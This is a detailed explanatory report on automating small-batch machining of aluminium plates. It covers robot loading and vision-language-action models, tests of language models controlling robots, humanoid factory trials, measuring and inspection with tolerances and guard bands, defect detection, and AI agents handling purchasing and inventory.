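An engineer usually programs an industrial robot by storing a series of positions, called waypoints, along with commands such as "close the gripper". The robot then replays the sequence. To load the plate, the arm would reach into a tray, grip a block, carry it to the open vice and push it against the stop. If every block starts in the same place, the arm can repeat these movements all day to within about a tenth of a millimetre.

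The robot won't detect an upside-down block or a chip in the vice unless someone has added a sensor for it. When the next order arrives, somebody has to change the gripper fingers, the tray and the waypoints, then run the motion slowly to check that the arm doesn't hit the machine door. Software can calculate many of the waypoints from the CAD model, but someone still has to change the fingers and tray by hand.

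Gupta (2025) argues in *Embodied AI for Smart Robotic Cells in Manufacturing Applications* that people can't program robots by hand for high-mix production, where a changeover should take only a few minutes. Workers therefore still do a lot of sanding, grinding and coating themselves. Gupta co-founded a company that sells robotic cells for this kind of work, so he has a commercial interest in automating it. He calculates that if a part needs 200 processing steps and the robot gets 99% of them right, it makes two errors per part on average. If the errors are independent, only 13% of the parts have none.

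Deburring needs more sensing than loading does. The plate's outer edges and the rims of its two bores total about 2 m, not counting pockets and threads. The milling machine can deburr much of this by running a pointed cutter along the edges that face up, but it can't easily reach places where holes meet inside a part. A robot can approach from more directions, but its actual position may be several tenths of a millimetre from the programmed one, and burrs vary in size, so a rigid tool might miss the burr or cut a groove in the plate. Engineers often mount the tool on a spring or air cylinder that keeps it pressed lightly against the edge.

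Assembly has a similar problem, because with the H7/g6 fit, the shaft's clearance in its bore is much smaller than the arm's likely position error. A person wiggles the shaft until it slides in, but a robot needs a flexible wrist or a force sensor to do the same.

### Learning from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces the waypoints with a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Engineers train it largely on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network turns the result into a sequence of 10 to 50 movements. The robot carries out the sequence, takes new pictures and repeats. The network in one widely used VLA, π0,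 runs about twice a second.

Engineers usually have to train the VLA further for each job, even though the instruction "put the block in the vice" would in principle work for blocks of many sizes without a new program. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how much work this training took for one job at a Siemens factory in Germany. The robot had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and push it into a gap in a cardboard box, low enough for the lid to close. The researchers recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in total, and used them to train π0.5, a successor to π0.

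The result did not meet the researchers' expectations. They give no overall success rate, but their breakdown of errors implies that at least 13 of about 30 attempts failed in the last trial. In the most common failure, something from the bag was left on top of the product.

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got much better results by using neural networks for only part of the job. Their two-armed robot picks up an electric motor, inserts three cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance, and solders them. An ordinary program controls the sequence and the motions that never change. Small networks, each trained on less than 20 minutes of data, handle the grasping, insertion and soldering.

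On a working production line, the robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, and 322 of its 324 cable connections were good. It took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. People still had to load and unload it every 12 to 15 minutes, and they repaired the two bad connections. When the researchers trained π0.5 on the same small amount of data, it did worse than their system, and on cable insertion it also did worse than a conventional controller. π0.5 might have done much better with ten hours of data.

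All the researchers work for Neuromeka, which owns the factory, and they spent a year developing the system. They estimate it could nearly double the output of that stage, because the operator can do other work while the robot solders. But the stage is a small part of making a motor, so total output would rise by only about 5%.

### Putting Claude in control

A VLA can move a part but isn't designed to plan a night's work or find out why a machine has stopped. General-purpose language models are better suited to that, so it matters how well they can control robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, tested twelve models from five companies, mostly in simulation. The robots included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and an arm, and the models controlled them in several ways:

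- choosing each motor's torque or, for the arm, each small movement of the gripper
- writing a Python program that then controlled the robot
- designing the rewards and training for a new controller
- giving instructions to a trained controller or correcting its movements

Claude Mythos Preview had the highest overall score, 0.389, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest, 0.115. These scores are normalised averages over tasks as different as balancing a pendulum and putting a plate on a stove, so the results for individual tasks are more informative.

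The arm is the closest to a machine shop's loading robot. When the models steered it directly through kitchen tasks, they succeeded in between 0% and 5.5% of attempts. The best result, 11 successes in 200 attempts, also came from Mythos Preview. The newer models often reached the right object but failed later in the task.

A fairly simple tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% on a smaller set of ten tasks. The researchers added a movable cursor to the view from the gripper's camera, which let the model look up which object was under the cursor and how far away it was. Judging positions from images was therefore a large part of the problem, although depth maps, which contain similar information, made little difference. In tests on a real four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small rubbish bin but concluded that it was out of the way and walked the robot into it.

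Speed is the main obstacle for legged robots. Controlling one directly in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but without extended reasoning the models produce only 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation of the legged robots while the models worked out the next command, but still no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers didn't pause the arm, because it can't fall over while it waits. A loading arm could wait several seconds before picking up a block, but it would need faster control if the block began to slip.

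Every language model completed many more tasks with the robot arm when it supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) than when it controlled the arm directly. The VLA, MolmoAct, proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. This worked better because MolmoAct already had the hand-eye coordination that the language models lacked.

Yet every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone on the standard tasks. MolmoAct was already good at these, so when the language model overrode it, the replacement was usually worse. Mythos Preview did worse here than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. Each model had only 36 attempts at these, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The results suggest letting the VLA work alone until something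 goes wrong, provided the language model can detect when that happens.

Newer models have come out since this study and may well do better. Berman and colleagues also warn that testing a model alone understates what it could do with access to a good controller. To use a robot, an AI system wouldn't need to be able to drive the motors itself.

Good movement commands aren't always enough, though. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach gave language models ready-made commands for picking up and placing simulated cubes, and the exact position of every cube. One task was to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third. Each upper cube hangs halfway over the edge and tends to fall off. The solution is to turn the bottom cube 45 degrees so its corners reach further under the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't find it in three attempts.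 The researchers' main criticism is that the models rarely experiment to learn more about a problem, as machinists do all the time with awkward parts.

### Robots on production lines

Several companies have used humanoids or similar robots in working factories. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics that load parts at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that a humanoid loads nuts at Xiaomi's car factory. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a robot that put sheet metal into a welding fixture.

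Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the job most like machine-shop work, in which a robot called G2 taps holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. All these figures seem to come from the companies involved, but for Le Café du Geek's *On a vu un robot humanoïde travailler dans une usine automobile*, journalists themselves timed a Unitree robot that moves plastic parts from a conveyor to a crate in Spain.

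| Job | Robot's time | Worker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bearing parts (Leju) | 35 to 40 s | about 15 s | over 98% |
| Loading nuts (Xiaomi) | not given | not given | 98%, against 99% for workers |
| Loading sheet metal (Figure) | target of 84 s | not given | target of over 99% |
| Tapping aluminium parts (G2) | 12.9 s at best | about 18 s | not given |
| Crating plastic parts (Unitree) | about 15 s | 5 s or less | no errors during the visit |

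A 98% success rate means one failure in every 50 attempts. A Leju robot working continuously would fail about every half hour, and the 15 together would fail about every two minutes. The failures would be harmless if the robots just tried again, but a person who had to fix each one would have little time for anything else. City News Service doesn't report how often people step in.

The ZhaoFeng robots have also worked less than the headline figures suggest. They helped to make 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, or one part a minute. A single robot could keep up that rate, since it takes 35 to 40 seconds per part. The 1,000 hours are therefore probably the total for all 15 robots, which would be less than 70 hours each in a year.

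Even this limited job required about 15,000 practice grasps, and the robots handle only parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 mm. *“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工* (董, 2026) reports that the robots fell over and dropped things at first. When production changes to a different part, engineers spend two or three hours adjusting the equipment. The company hopes robots will eventually make these adjustments outside working hours, which would automate some of the setup as well as the loading.

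Xiaomi's robot improved quickly at one job. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reports that the first trial lasted three hours and met the line's pace of 76 seconds. Four months later, the failure rate had fallen from about one in ten to one in fifty, still twice the rate for workers. But the robot failed 10% of the time at two newly added jobs, sorting console panels and folding parts bins. In high-mix production, a robot that needs months to improve at each job would be of little use.

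Figure's robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, three per cycle. It averaged about 150 seconds per cycle, against a target of 84 seconds, although it may have spent some of that time waiting for the line. Figure aimed for no human interventions but doesn't publish how many there were.

One long run is better evidence of reliability than many short demonstrations. *Habilis-β* (2026) warns that a robot can do well in single attempts from a prepared start, then get rapidly worse when repeating the task. In another trial that Xinhua describes, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If that is accurate, its true failure rate was probably below one in 760, but only for that job under the trial's conditions.

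It is also unclear whether these jobs need a humanoid. A fixed arm can load a machine in as little as 10 seconds, according to City News Service, and Le Café du Geek says an ordinary six-axis arm could do the crating job in Spain. A humanoid's advantage is that a factory can move it to another job without rebuilding the workstation. Many of the published jobs are too repetitive to test that advantage. For example, Le Fil Robotique's *Le MIRO U à six bras de Midea a fixé les vis* (2026) describes a six-armed robot that screwed back panels onto 100,000 washing machines in three months.

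Robot makers are starting to look for better measures. The Chinese company AGIBOT has proposed multiplying the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and their output relative to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. Judging how far robots replace people would also require knowing how many hours people spend training, rescuing and repairing them.

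### Is control or hardware the limit?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that robot hardware is already good enough but lacks an intelligent controller. He points out that industrial arms have exceeded human strength and precision for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are just two rigid fingers on a cable. Binder concludes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, although he doesn't think current systems are close to that.

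Remote control by a person is a good test of this argument because it combines existing hardware with human intelligence. In the Siemens packaging job, operators took about 14 seconds per recording on average, and the researchers discarded less than 5% of the recordings because of errors. The same arms failed far more often under the VLA's control, which suggests that control was a bigger limit than the arms for this job.

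The hardware still limited what the operators could do. People who pack these bags by hand shake the contents to the bottom and curl the bag to fit the gap. The operators couldn't do either consistently by remote control, so Zhu and colleagues designed a simpler procedure. They also traced many of the VLA's failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag. A more intelligent controller would still have a blocked view, but it could flag the need for another camera, which would be cheap to add.

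Touch is harder to replace. Karvonen's example of a fingertip feeling a 25-micrometre step applies to finding a burr or a badly seated block. Neuromeka's cameras couldn't reliably show when a cable was stuck, so Kim and colleagues put a force sensor under the motor. Xiaomi's robot uses a separate touch-based model to adjust its grip, and BMW Group (2026) reports that the next Figure robot will have touch sensors in its hands. Binder's split-hook example is less convincing than it first appears, because the wearer feels some of the gripping force through the cable and usually has another hand. But a robot doesn't need a human sense of touch for every job. A machine's probe can check whether a block is seated properly, probably more accurately than a hand.

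Maintenance is a more serious problem for Binder's view. The forearm was the part of Figure's robot that failed most often at BMW, and the company redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. Figure reports few failures overall but gives no rate. If, hypothetically, each robot needed one forearm repair every 1,250 hours, a hundred robots working around the clock would need about two repairs a day.

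An AI that could do all human cognitive work could diagnose these faults and design a more durable forearm. It would still need a person or another robot to open the broken arm, replace the part and test it. This work is much less repetitive than loading bearings, and none of the factory trials described here included repairing a robot or a machine tool.

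## Measuring the finished part

After deburring, an inspector checks the five plates against the drawing and accepts each one, sends it back for rework or scraps it. The inspector usually has to scrap a plate if a bore is 5 micrometres too large. If the bore is 5 micrometres too small, the machinist can take another light cut, but has to centre the boring bar very accurately on the existing hole or the spacing will change.

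The machinist also uses the results to decide whether to adjust the process. For example, bores measuring 25.019 mm on the first plate are within the limits of 25.000 to 25.021 mm, but the machinist would still adjust the boring head before cutting the next plate, because a slight drift would put its bores out of tolerance.

### The plate on a coordinate measuring machine

A CMM touches the plate with a small ball, usually ruby, on the end of a thin stylus. It records the ball's position at each touch, and software calculates the dimensions from these positions.

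Someone first has to wipe off the chips and coolant, since a speck 10 micrometres thick on the wall of a bore could take up half the permitted range. The plate also has to cool, or the spacing will measure too long. In *CMM Measurement Strategies*, a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Flack (2001) advises waiting until the part reaches room temperature and keeping the CMM close to 20 °C. Software can correct for expansion, but the correction is only as accurate as the values it uses for the plate's temperature and expansion rate.

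The operator clamps the plate lightly, since the probe barely pushes on it and a tight clamp would bend it. Flack recommends measuring everything in one setup if possible, and measuring critical lengths along only one of the machine's axes, so the operator lines up the two bores along one axis. The operator also touches the probe to a reference sphere of known size so that the software can calculate the effective diameter of the probe's ball. An error of 3 micrometres in that diameter would make every bore measure 3 micrometres too large or too small.

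Next, the CMM finds the datums by touching the milled face, a long side and one end in the same 3-2-1 pattern used to locate the block for cutting.

The CMM then probes each bore at several depths, and the software fits a cylinder to the points. Three points are enough to define a circle, but not to check whether the hole is round. If a bore has three slight lobes, even six evenly spaced points can all land where the lobes cross the average circle, so the bore looks perfectly round. In one case Flack shows, six points miss the lobing completely and seven detect at least 79% of it.

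The choice of fit can also change whether a part passes. Suppose a bore is slightly oval, 25.004 mm across one way and 24.998 mm the other. A cylinder fitted to the average has a diameter of 25.001 mm, which passes, but the largest pin that would go in is 24.998 mm, which fails. Two competent programmers could reach different verdicts on the same plate if the drawing doesn't specify which fit to use.

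### What the spacing tolerance covers

The simplest way to specify the spacing is 250 ± 0.025 mm, but this leaves some errors uncontrolled. If the second bore leans, the spacing could be 250.000 mm at the top of the plate and 250.040 mm at the bottom. A CMM program that probed only near the top would pass the plate.

Engineers can avoid this ambiguity with a geometric tolerance, which defines a region that a surface or axis must stay inside. For the plate, the engineer might name the milled face, the first bore and the long side as datums, and give the second bore a position tolerance of 0.05 mm. The second bore's axis must then stay within an imaginary cylinder 0.05 mm in diameter throughout the plate's thickness. This cylinder is square to the milled face, and its centre is exactly 250 mm from the first bore, measured parallel to the long side.

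Suppose the second bore is 0.020 mm too far away and also 0.020 mm off to one side. The distance between the bores is 250.020 mm, so the plate meets the plain ± tolerance. But the second bore's axis is 0.028 mm from its ideal position, outside the cylinder's radius of 0.025 mm, so the plate fails the position tolerance. The sideways error is harmless if the plate only has to hold two shafts the right distance apart, but it may matter if the plate's edge also has to line up with another part.

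### How much of the tolerance the shop can use

Suppose the shop's bore measurements have an expanded uncertainty of 3 micrometres, meaning the true diameter is within 3 micrometres of the measured one about 95% of the time. A bore that measures 25.020 mm is probably good, but it could be too large. The shop therefore needs a safety margin, called a guard band, at each end of the permitted range.

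Older editions of ISO 14253-1, the international standard for these decisions, set the guard band at the full expanded uncertainty of 3 micrometres, so the shop could accept bores across only 15 of the 21 micrometres. The current edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), calls for a 95% probability that the part is within its limits. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), an identical national edition, the guard band is normally 1.65 times the standard uncertainty. The standard uncertainty is half the expanded uncertainty, or 1.5 micrometres, so the guard band is about 2.5 micrometres and the shop can accept bores across 16 micrometres. The new guard band is smaller because a bore that measures close to the upper limit has almost no chance of being below the lower one. If the uncertainty doubled, the usable range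 would shrink to 11 micrometres.

By default, the uncertainty counts against whoever makes the measurement. A customer who wants to reject a plate has to show that it is bad, so the guard bands lie outside the limits instead of inside. If both sides have the same uncertainty and measure a bore at 25.020 mm, the shop can't prove that it is good and the customer can't prove that it is bad. The Bureau of Indian Standards points out that a reseller can then be unable to sell the part as good or return it as faulty. The parties can agree on a different rule, but must put it in writing.

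Differences between instruments can be much larger than 3 micrometres. Ahsan, Samadi and Raman (2026), in *Tolerance-Dependent Inspection Disagreement Between a Fixed CMM and a Portable Articulated-Arm CMM*, compared recorded measurements from a fixed CMM and a jointed arm that an operator moves by hand. The fixed machine's readings were about 11 micrometres higher. This difference was almost identical for a sphere's diameter and a cube's length, which is odd and may reflect a common offset in the records. On all four checks of shape, such as flatness, one instrument's result was within the 10-micrometre limit and the other's was outside it. There was no reference measurement to show which was right. The comparison shows that the choice of instrument can change whether a part passes a check, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

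### Errors that measuring again won't reveal

Shops test their measuring methods with gauge studies. In a typical study, three people each measure the same ten parts two or three times without seeing the earlier readings. The analysis separates real differences between the parts from differences between people and between one person's repeated readings. By a common rule of thumb, the spread of the measurement error, taken as six standard deviations, is good if it is less than 10% of the tolerance and unacceptable if it is more than 30%. For the bores, a standard deviation of 0.7 micrometres gives a spread of 4.2 micrometres, or 20% of the tolerance, which is borderline.

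A gauge that always reads 5 micrometres too high can pass this test because its readings agree with each other. The shop has to measure something of known size, such as a calibrated ring, to find such errors.

The same weakness affects probing on the machine that cut the part. Suppose the milling machine's scale is slightly stretched, so that the spindle moves 250.030 mm when the control shows 250.000 mm. The machine will bore the holes 30 micrometres too far apart, but its probe will measure the spacing as 250.000 mm because it uses the same scale.

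Probing on the machine is much better for checking diameters. The same stretch amounts to only 3 micrometres over a 25 mm bore, and the probe can detect errors from a worn or bent cutter because it doesn't share them. To check the spacing, the shop could keep a calibrated 250 mm bar next to the plate and compare the two, or use a CMM.

### Writing the inspection program automatically

A coordinate measuring machine (CMM) needs a program too, and for a small batch, writing the program can take longer than measuring the parts. Metrology News reports that most of this programming is still heavily manual. Software can do more of it when the CAD model includes machine-readable tolerances, each linked to the faces it applies to.

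Uski, Nieminen and Ellman (2023), in *Will Model-Based Definition Accelerate the Inspection Phase in the Manufacturing Process?*, timed four methods. These are the results for the machined part that took longer to program by hand, with totals calculated for a batch of five:

| Method | Programming | Measuring each part | Total for five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, from a drawing | 60 min | 4.1 min | 80 min |
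| By hand, with a CAD model | 28 min | 4.3 min | 49 min |
| Automatic, from an annotated model | 5 min | 5.8 min | 34 min |
| Automatic, but the operator chooses the probe | 5 min | 3.7 min | 24 min |

The fully automatic program measured more slowly because it sometimes changed or turned the probe for no clear benefit. For more than 32 parts, programming by hand would have been faster overall. An operator with over 20 years' experience fixed this by choosing the probe, which apparently added no programming time. The test used only one operator and one software package, and the software didn't recognise every annotation.

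A pilot at the defence company Raytheon suggests that complicated parts need more correction. Nielsen, Bergsma and Campbell, in *CMM Automation from MBD*, estimated that programming one part by hand would take 16 hours. With an annotated model it took three hours, two of them spent on manual editing. Two of the three presenters worked for other companies involved in the pilot, so they may have had an interest in a good result. The presenters also show how an annotation can be clear to a person but not to software. A note applies a tolerance "at 4 locations", but the model links it to only one of the four holes.

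The savings are smaller as a share of the whole job. In an experiment on two one-off machined parts, Uski, Ellman and colleagues found that switching from drawings to CAD models saved 28 to 29% of the manufacturing and inspection time (*Model-based definition accelerates product life cycle in manufacturing and inspection phase*). Adding machine-readable tolerances saved only another 5 to 9%.

### Scanners, X-rays and an inspection robot

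Optical scanners capture millions of points without touching the part, so they are good at showing whether a casting has warped or a pocket is missing. They work less well on shiny metal and can't measure far into a narrow hole. Computed tomography (CT) takes X-ray images from many angles and reconstructs the whole part, including internal passages that no probe can reach. Its resolution depends on the size of the part. If a detector 2,000 pixels wide covers the 300 mm plate, each pixel represents 0.15 mm. Software can locate an edge to a fraction of a pixel, but a CMM would still be a better choice for the bores.

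Robots can turn a part over so that a scanner reaches every side. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes FRAME, a system with two robot arms for inspecting small batches. A vision-language model interprets the request and identifies which side of the part is visible. A vision-language-action model moves the part, and conventional software calculates the dimensions from a laser scan.

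FRAME's software passes a part only when it has a valid measurement of every required feature from the correct side. The learned models can't pass a part themselves, and the software sends unresolved parts to a person. This protects against passing a part after the robot has turned the plate the wrong way and measured the wrong pocket. Chen and colleagues report that FRAME produced fewer false accepts than a fixed inspection sequence or a vision-language model without these checks.

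Most of the test parts were 3D-printed. The researchers recorded 60 demonstrations for each movement of each basic shape. FRAME also applies the drawing's limits without a guard band. Its scanner takes points 25 micrometres apart across the surface. Fitting a circle to many points gives a finer result than this spacing, but an H7 bore would be a hard test.

### Finding rare defects

A part can have the right dimensions and still be bad because of a scratch or a crack. Neural networks can find such defects in photographs, but they also flag harmless marks.

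*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that Bosch uses in production to inspect fuel-injector needles. The system takes 36 pictures of each needle as it turns. One network outlines marks on the seat, which includes the sealing line, and another looks for defects on the shaft. In a test on 380 needles, a rule that rejected any needle with even one flagged picture caught all 104 bad ones but also rejected 58% of the good ones.

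The developers then added ten rules based on Bosch's existing quality standards. For example, the software ignores very small marks but rejects a needle if one picture shows more than five marks that would be acceptable individually. False rejections fell to 11%, or 30 of the 276 good needles, and the system still caught all the bad ones. The networks hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from rules that people had already written. Inspection was also 27% faster per needle than by hand.

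The system caught all 104 bad needles in the test, but it could still miss up to about 3% of bad needles. The test set also had an unusually high share of bad needles, more than a quarter. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a set of Bosch production records in which only 0.6% of nearly 1.2 million items were faulty. If the needles had the same fault rate, a batch of 10,000 would contain 60 bad ones. The system would reject those along with about 1,080 good ones, so about 19 out of every 20 rejected needles would be good. Scrapping all the rejects would be wasteful, but a person could recheck them with about a ninth of the work of inspecting the whole batch.

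Training is also difficult because defects are rare. At that fault rate, 1,000 needles would provide only six bad examples, and five new plates would probably provide none.

Human inspectors miss defects, so a system can replace them without being perfect. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) describes a vial-inspection machine that has to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same test kit. The machine examines each vial ten times and has to be right at least seven times for the result to count as correct. Its average accuracy across good and defective vials was 97.6%.

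### Which decisions still need people

Some decisions stay with people because they are technically hard, and others because a contract or law requires it.

First-article inspection checks an early part against every requirement on the drawing. It catches mistakes that would otherwise repeat in every part. An AI system could compare the measurements with the drawing, but the check needs to be independent, because a wrong part would pass if the same misreading of a dimension went into both the cutting program and the inspection program. Aerospace customers often also require a formal report and their own approval before regular deliveries begin. The shop could do the same technical check on the first plate without the formal report or customer approval.

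A part that fails inspection may still be usable. Suppose one plate's spacing is 250.030 mm, 5 micrometres over the limit, and the plate that slides over its shafts measures 250.015 mm. If each shaft has 20 micrometres of clearance in the second plate, the pair will fit together, although a replacement plate might not. In the process that Uski, Nieminen and Ellman describe, a design engineer decides whether to change the model or machine the part again. An AI system that knew the whole machine and had the measurements could probably make this decision well, but the shop would still need the customer's permission, called a concession, to ship the plate, because it had promised plates within the drawing's limits.

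Measurements can help trace a fault to its cause. A wrong work offset shifts both bores by the same amount, boring a plate while it is warm leaves them too close together once it cools, and a chip under a plate usually spoils only that plate. Software can recognise these patterns when it has good records, but confirming the cause may mean inspecting the vice or remeasuring a plate after it cools.

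The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that suppliers customarily provide proof that everything they deliver meets its specification. A signed certificate mainly gives the customer someone to hold responsible, and the signature doesn't make the measurements more accurate. For aircraft parts, regulators generally require an authorised person to sign the release.

An AI system making equipment for itself could do without signatures and concessions, but it would still need accurate measurements. These depend on reference objects that laboratories have compared with national standards. If its 250 mm reference bar were really 250.030 mm long, its plates would pass inspection and fit each other, but they might not fit parts made elsewhere.

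## Materials, cutting tools and spare parts

A shop that had automated every step from drawing to inspection would still need other companies to supply the aluminium, cutters and coolant for the five plates, and might need them to coat and deliver the finished parts. Software can now place and follow up many of these orders, but it can't speed up a supplier's furnace or a delivery lorry.

### What the shop buys for five plates

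| What the shop needs | Who usually arranges it | If it is late | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawn 6061 blocks with a certificate | Buyer | Cutting can't start | The customer may reject the finished plates |
| Cutters and holders | Machinist or buyer | Another cutter may do, but more slowly | The holder may hit the part |
| Coolant | Whoever maintains the machines | The machine may have to stop | The aluminium may stain |
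| Gauges and their calibration | Inspector | The plates wait for inspection | Bad plates may pass |
| Anodising (a protective coating) | Buyer, through an outside firm | The finished plates wait | The bores may be too small |
| Packaging and transport | Shipping clerk or owner | The customer's assembly waits | A dent may spoil a datum face |

The mill that made the metal issues a certificate that identifies the batch and gives its composition and strength. Aluminium alloys look alike, so the shop relies on this document. If it is missing, a handheld X-ray analyser can check the composition, but not whether the mill heat-treated the metal correctly.

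Anodising can spoil a plate that has already passed inspection. The anodiser hangs the plate in acid and passes a current through it, which turns the surface into a hard oxide that takes up more room than the metal it replaces. About a third of a common 10-micrometre coating builds up above the original surface, so each bore becomes about 7 micrometres narrower. A bore that measured 25.004 mm would shrink to 24.997 mm, which is too small. The machinist can bore the holes slightly larger, or the anodiser can plug them, but they have to agree on this before cutting starts.

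Waiting for suppliers can take much longer than making the plates. In the earlier example, the shop spent about ten and a half hours on the whole batch. If the blocks took a week to arrive and anodising took two more, the order would take more than three weeks, and doubling the shop's speed would save less than a day.

### How long companies wait

The Institute for Supply Management (ISM), an American association of purchasing professionals, surveys manufacturers every month about how far ahead they commit to purchases. Textile World (2026) reprints the results for July 2026:

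| Type of purchase | Average | 30 days or less | 60 to 90 days | Six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production materials | 87 days | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Maintenance, repair and operating supplies | 50 days | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Capital equipment | 172 days | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The aluminium is a production material. Cutters, coolant and spare parts mostly belong in the second row, and a milling machine belongs in the third. The categories are very broad, and a few slow purchases raise the averages a lot. The 18% of companies that wait six months or more account for nearly half of the 87-day average for materials. Ordinary 6061 bar probably arrives sooner than most materials, because distributors stock it and can often deliver within days.

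In November 2026, ISM's index showed slower deliveries for the twelfth month in a row, according to MHL News' *ISM* (2026). ISM considers this typical when demand rises, according to The Rio Times' *US Factory Index Holds at 55.4 in November* (2026). If many automated factories were built quickly, many buyers would therefore be ordering the same equipment at once, which would tend to lengthen lead times.

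### Working out when to reorder

Purchasing software has long handled items that a shop uses steadily. It compares the stock with a target and orders the difference. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, use a textbook formula for the target:

*S* = *μL* + *zσ*√*L*

Here *μ* is average weekly use, *σ* is the standard deviation of weekly use, *L* is the number of weeks an order has to cover, and *z* reflects how much protection the shop wants against running out. The first term is the expected demand during the lead time, and the second is the safety stock.

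Suppose a shop uses an average of 20 carbide cutters of one size a week, with a standard deviation of 4. It checks the stock weekly and delivery takes three weeks, so the cutters in stock and on order after today's order must last four weeks, until next week's order arrives. The shop expects to use 80 cutters in that time. If being one cutter short costs 20 times as much as keeping a spare for a week, the safety factor *z* should be about 1.67, which gives a 95% chance of not running out. The safety stock is then 1.67 × 4 × √4, or about 13 cutters. Each week, the software orders enough to bring the total in stock and on order up to 93.

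A safety stock of 13 cutters assumes that the supplier always delivers on time. If the delivery time has a standard deviation of one week, the standard deviation of demand over the four weeks rises from 8 cutters to √(8² + 20²), or about 22. The shop then needs a safety stock of 36, so an unreliable supplier is a bigger problem for it than irregular use.

Because the shop buys the aluminium blocks for a single order, planning software works backwards from the delivery date instead of using the formula. If the plates have to leave on 30 November, and the metal takes 7 days to arrive, machining takes 3 and anodising takes 14, the buyer has to order the blocks by 6 November. If a supplier changes its lead time and nobody updates the software, that date will be wrong.

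### AI agents as buyers

Language models are well suited to keeping those records up to date. Some suppliers use portals or standard electronic messages that ordinary software can read, but many still send PDFs. SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026) describes a Danish wholesaler of steel and electrical products that receives about 60% of its order confirmations as unstructured documents. Its AI agents now read these documents, compare them with the original orders and update the delivery dates. The wholesaler handles more than 100,000 confirmations a year and expects to save the work of three or four full-time employees, which is only about three or four minutes per confirmation. Staff still handle the complicated exceptions.

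PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor* reports a bigger effect from one agent, which handles messages with more than 600 suppliers and cut the manufacturer's back orders by 25%. Both this figure and the Danish one come from companies with an interest in the technology.

AI can also speed up the search for new suppliers. When conflict threatened shipments of plastic resin through the Strait of Hormuz, the purchasing director of Kaysun, a Wisconsin moulding company, used AI to assess the risks and identify alternatives. The work took six hours instead of two weeks, according to Insight on Business' *AI transforms procurement from back office task to strategic front line*. She still considers AI "only a tool" whose facts a buyer has to check.

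Deciding how much to order is harder to delegate. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared ordering methods on 1,320 simulated cases, scoring each by its profit as a share of what perfect ordering would earn. A conventional rule similar to the one above averaged 0.445, and Gemini 3 Flash deciding alone averaged 0.494. The model did best, at 0.538, when it saw the rule's recommendation and could override it.

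The model helped most when deliveries were unreliable. When a quarter of all orders never arrived, the rule alone scored only 0.154, because it could not detect lost orders, while the model combined with the rule's recommendation scored 0.385. When demand was steady and deliveries were reliable, however, the rule scored 0.80 and the model alone only 0.65, partly because it treated random variation as a trend. The model alone also kept almost the same amount of stock whether running out was cheap or expensive. A machine shop should keep a much larger safety margin for a filter the machine cannot run without than for labels.

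People improved the results when they made every final decision. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants and three cases, the model with the rule's advice scored 0.482 on average, and the average rose to 0.534 when a person could change each order. When people could only give the model guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464, no better than the model without human help. This result might differ with stronger models.

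Deb and Krishnan found that some newer AI models could recognise a supply problem and still respond badly to it. Four models managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden disruptions such as port congestion and failing suppliers. Each identified 84% to 88% of the disruptions, usually within a week. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 did worse on average than a textbook formula that took no account of warning signs. GPT-5.4 did best, but its improvement over the formula was only 62% of that achieved by a statistical program, which was given the same weekly information plus the true odds of each disruption.

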